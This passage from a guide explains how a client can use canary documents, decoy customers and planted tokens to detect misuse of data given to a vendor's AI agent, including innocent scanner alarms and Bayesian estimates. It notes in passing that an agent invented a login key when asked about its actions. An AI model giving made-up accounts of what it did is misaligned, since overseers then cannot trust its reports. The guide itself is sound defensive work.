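**Mail scanners.** Microsoft's Safe Links service checks the links in incoming email before delivery and tests a web address in the background if it has no established reputation. A token's address has probably never had a visitor, so it is likely to be tested. If one of the vendor's employees emails a file from the renewal folder to a colleague, the alarm could come from Microsoft's network before the colleague reads the message.

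In *Microsoft clicks appearing in UrlClickEvents*, Kotowska (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum why a log of link clicks included some from Microsoft's own network addresses. A Microsoft moderator listed likely causes, including security scans, previews that mail programs load in advance, and content indexing. Timing can help identify these clicks. Jericho Security's *Classify click false positives*, a guide for investigating suspicious clicks in email campaigns, treats many clicks within seconds of delivery as a sign of a scanner.

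When someone posts a link in Slack, a program automatically visits the page to build a preview, and the user agent identifies the program. Slack stores the result for about 30 minutes, so several posts of the same link may cause only one visit. If nobody at the client posted the link, the client should find out who did and where they got it.

**Malware scanners.** Microsoft's Safe Attachments opens files from SharePoint and OneDrive in an isolated environment to see what they do. It doesn't scan every file, and it uses signals such as sharing and guest activity to find malicious ones. Sharing the renewal folder with an outside vendor could therefore prompt the client's own scanner to open the canary document on the day the task starts. Thinkst notes that this kind of scanning is routine in cloud storage.

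Thinkst adds a note to an alert that appears to come from a known scanner. Thinkst's *Incidents* lists such notes for products from Microsoft, McAfee, Avast and others. One of the help pages titled *Why am I seeing this note?* covers Wildfire, a service that opens suspicious PDFs uploaded by Palo Alto Networks' security appliances. Thinkst still warns against ignoring such an alert. A Wildfire alert suggests that the file passed through a network with one of these appliances. If neither the client nor the vendor has one, the file may have reached another company.

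**Secret scanners.** Companies use tools such as TruffleHog to look for their own exposed keys, and when one of these tools tests a planted key, it sets off the key's alarm. Thinkst has notes for alarms caused by GitHub's scanner and by TruffleHog, and the TruffleHog note includes a button that stops notifications about similar alarms. A client should be slow to press it, because the thief at Grafana Labs used TruffleHog, and a company that had silenced those alarms could have missed the theft.

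**Backup and inventory software.** Backup software usually copies a file without opening it in Word or Acrobat, so it rarely sets off a canary document. But it may set off a decoy database table, because it reads every table. Inventory software can also set off decoy user accounts. Liongard, which makes software for managing IT systems, says that one of its tools requests information on every account in a company's directory, and that Microsoft's monitoring can't distinguish this from an intruder's search. Microsoft retired one of its alerts for queries about decoy accounts in June 2024 and advised customers to write their own searches instead (Microsoft, *MC797115*, 2024).

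A client's own staff can set off an alarm. Before Grafana Labs announced its tokens internally, a handful of employees triggered some while looking around. After asking them why they had opened the credentials, the security team closed the alerts. Before accusing a vendor, a client should question its own employees and check the register for a recorded test.

An honest agent may open a canary document or follow a planted link as part of its task, so the client should reread the agent's instructions. The client should also ask whether an employee told the agent to use a decoy tool without knowing it was a decoy, since the coding agent in Thinkst's test called one when asked.

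### The renewal report over three weeks

Suppose the client has planted 20 false customers, including Tom Hallett, and has put a canary document in the renewal folder. Vendor A's agent may read all of it. The client is in New York.

| Time | Event | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, December 7, 2:00 p.m. | Vendor A's account starts reading the customer table | The vendor received the records | Someone else had the vendor's credential |
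| Monday, December 7, 2:40 p.m. | The canary document contacts its server | A program opened the file during the task | The agent, a scanner at either company, or an employee |
| Tuesday, December 8, noon | The client ends the vendor's access | Any later use depends on data that had already left, unless there was another leak | Another credential still works |
| Tuesday, December 29, 10:15 a.m. | Hallett's address receives an email | Someone obtained the address and used it | A guess, a leak from the client, or the client's own staff |

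The document alarm is very weak evidence of misuse, because the client allowed the agent to open the file. The network address in the alert may show whether the agent or a scanner triggered it. If the vendor's machine opened the file, the alarm also shows that the document could contact its server from that machine, which makes any later silence slightly more informative.

The email deserves a full investigation. Suppose it comes from a competitor and offers Hallett a better price "before your contract ends on January 19", the date in his false record. The vendor's access ended three weeks earlier. If the address came from the vendor's copy, someone must have kept the address in the meantime.

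The renewal date makes a lucky guess very unlikely. The client can also check its control addresses, which it kept out of every vendor's data. If those have also received mail, someone may be sending messages to every likely name, or the client itself may have a leak.

A leak from the client is harder to rule out. Hallett's account was in the finished report, so anyone at the client who received it before the false accounts were removed could have passed on his details. The client should check who opened the report and who had access to vendor A's marked copy. If it finds no leak of its own, the email is strong evidence that someone used data from the vendor's copy. That person may be a subcontractor or an intruder rather than the vendor.

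An honest vendor would be just as likely as a dishonest one to set off the document alarm on Monday afternoon, so the alarm adds no evidence for the same conclusion.

#### How much an alarm should change the client's mind

The answer depends heavily on how often innocent causes produce the same alarm. Suppose the client initially thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will keep and misuse the vendor's copy. If that happens, the decoy customers have a 64% chance of raising an alarm. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that they will receive mail for some other reason.

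In 1,000 such tasks, the client would expect 100 cases of misuse, 64 of which would cause an alarm. The other 900 tasks would cause 9 false alarms, so 64 of the 73 alarms, or about 88%, would be due to misuse. If innocent causes set off an alarm in 10% of the tasks without misuse, there would be 90 false alarms, and only 64 of the 154 alarms, or about 42%, would be due to misuse.

### What to ask the vendor

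The client's first questions should not mention Hallett. If it asks who received the customer table and where the copies are now, the vendor has to answer without knowing which record turned up. The client can compare the answer with its evidence, and the other canaries stay secret. It can then ask the vendor to produce:

- the names of the subcontractors and model providers that handled the task, and the storage settings the vendor used with each;
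- logs of when its systems saved, exported and deleted the client's records;
- the network addresses its agents and security scanners used during the task;
- records of any break-in since the task began.

These requests are urgent. A model provider that keeps prompts for 30 days would delete the December 7 prompts on January 6, eight days after the email to Hallett. On December 29, the client should ask the vendor in writing to preserve the relevant logs and to have its providers do the same.

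A request to preserve logs can conflict with the client's own demand for deletion, because some logs may contain customer records. The request should specify which logs to keep, who may see them and when to delete them. If the contract required the vendor to erase prompts immediately, the client shouldn't treat missing prompts as a sign of guilt.

A certificate of deletion is only the vendor's statement that it deleted the data. A log from the vendor's storage provider is better evidence, though it covers only that provider. Asking the agent itself is no use because agents can invent answers, as Thinkst found when one made up a login key.

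Some evidence belongs to companies that have no contract with the client. NIST notes that investigators typically need a court order to get an internet provider's records and suggests looking for the same information elsewhere. The headers on the client's own copy of the email to Hallett may identify the service that sent it.

### Making the client's record credible

A vendor that denies the leak might argue that the client invented Hallett after the email arrived. The client can answer this if it registers the token before the task, computes a digest of the register on the morning of December 7, and leaves the digest with its lawyers. If the register still has the same digest a year later, Hallett was already listed under vendor A before the agent read anything. The client has to keep that exact version of the file, because adding even a test date would change the digest.

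The vendor could also argue that one of the client's employees sent the email. This argument is weaker when fewer people can read the register. NIST says an independent third party is preferable if a member of the investigating team may have been involved. The person who planted the canaries shouldn't be the only one who examines the alarm.

**Clocks.** The client should synchronize the clocks on its database, mail server and token server with the same time source, and record any difference between them before the task. Thinkst's *Timestamp difference on Incidents* warns that the clock on a decoy device can drift, and that an offline device delivers its alert late. A ten-minute error would matter if the canary document's alarm had gone off at 12:05 p.m. on Tuesday, five minutes after the vendor's access ended, but it doesn't matter for an email that arrives three weeks after the task.

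Digital data is easy to change, but there are powerful ways to prevent and detect changes (Guttman, White and Walraven, *Digital Evidence Preservation*, 2022). NIST recommends a secure central server for logs, much like the separate account suggested earlier for the access log. In a dispute with a vendor, the client's own administrators may also have a motive to tamper, so the client should send the logs to an account those administrators can't change, or leave digests of the logs with its lawyers as well.

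The evidence may also have to last for years. Guttman and colleagues estimate that, without power, a solid-state drive reliably keeps data for less than a year and a hard disk for less than two, while tape lasts about 20 years. A client that keeps the only copy on an unplugged portable drive could find it unreadable when the case reaches court.

### What silence is worth

Suppose instead that no message ever reaches Hallett or the other false customers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this should reassure the client:

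*probability of misuse after silence = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

Here *p* is the probability, before the task, that someone would keep and misuse the data, and *d* is the probability that the canaries would go off in that case. The formula assumes that the canaries never go off if nobody misuses the data.

With *p* at 10%, the client would again expect 100 cases of misuse in 1,000 tasks:

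| Chance of an alarm after misuse | Silent cases with misuse | Silent cases without misuse | Probability of misuse after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 36 | 900 | 3.8% |
| 9.5% | 90.5 | 900 | 9.1% |

Both chances of an alarm come from the earlier coverage formula with 20 decoys, the first assuming the vendor copied the whole table and the second assuming it copied a tenth. Silence is therefore fairly good evidence against misuse of the whole table, but almost no evidence against misuse of 1,000 records. If all the alarms depend on a single mailing that has a 5% chance of happening, silence lowers the probability of misuse only from 10% to about 9.5%.

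The 10% is the client's own estimate, and if it is wrong, it can't be corrected from the canaries' silence alone. With a prior of 30%, silence from the same canaries, which had a 64% chance of going off, would leave a probability of about 13%.

Silence is also weaker evidence soon after the task. Suppose the 64% applies to a full year, but only half of those alarms would come in the first six months. After six months without an alarm, *d* is 32% and the probability of misuse is still 7%. The client needs to keep its addresses working for the whole year before it can use the lower figure.

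The alarms may also have failed. Grafana Labs warns that an owner can't see any alarms if the system that monitors its tokens goes down. If there is a 20% chance that the client's mail server lost every message to the false customers, *d* falls from 64% to about 51%, and the probability after silence rises from 3.8% to 5.1%. The client should test the tokens regularly and record the results, because a successful test at the end of the year doesn't show that the tokens worked in March.

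#### Copies that nobody uses

Canaries that depend on use can't detect a copy that nobody uses, such as a forgotten log. Suppose the client's estimates before the task are:

- a 10% chance that someone will keep and misuse the data;
- a 20% chance that someone will keep it but never use it;
- a 70% chance that everyone will delete it.

If *d* is 64%, silence lowers the probability of misuse to 3.8%, as before. But the probability of an unused copy rises slightly, from 20% to about 21%, because misuse is now less likely. There is still about a 25% chance that a copy exists. More false customers would reduce the chance of undetected misuse, but the client would need deletion logs from the vendor, an audit or some other evidence from the machines to find out about an unused copy.
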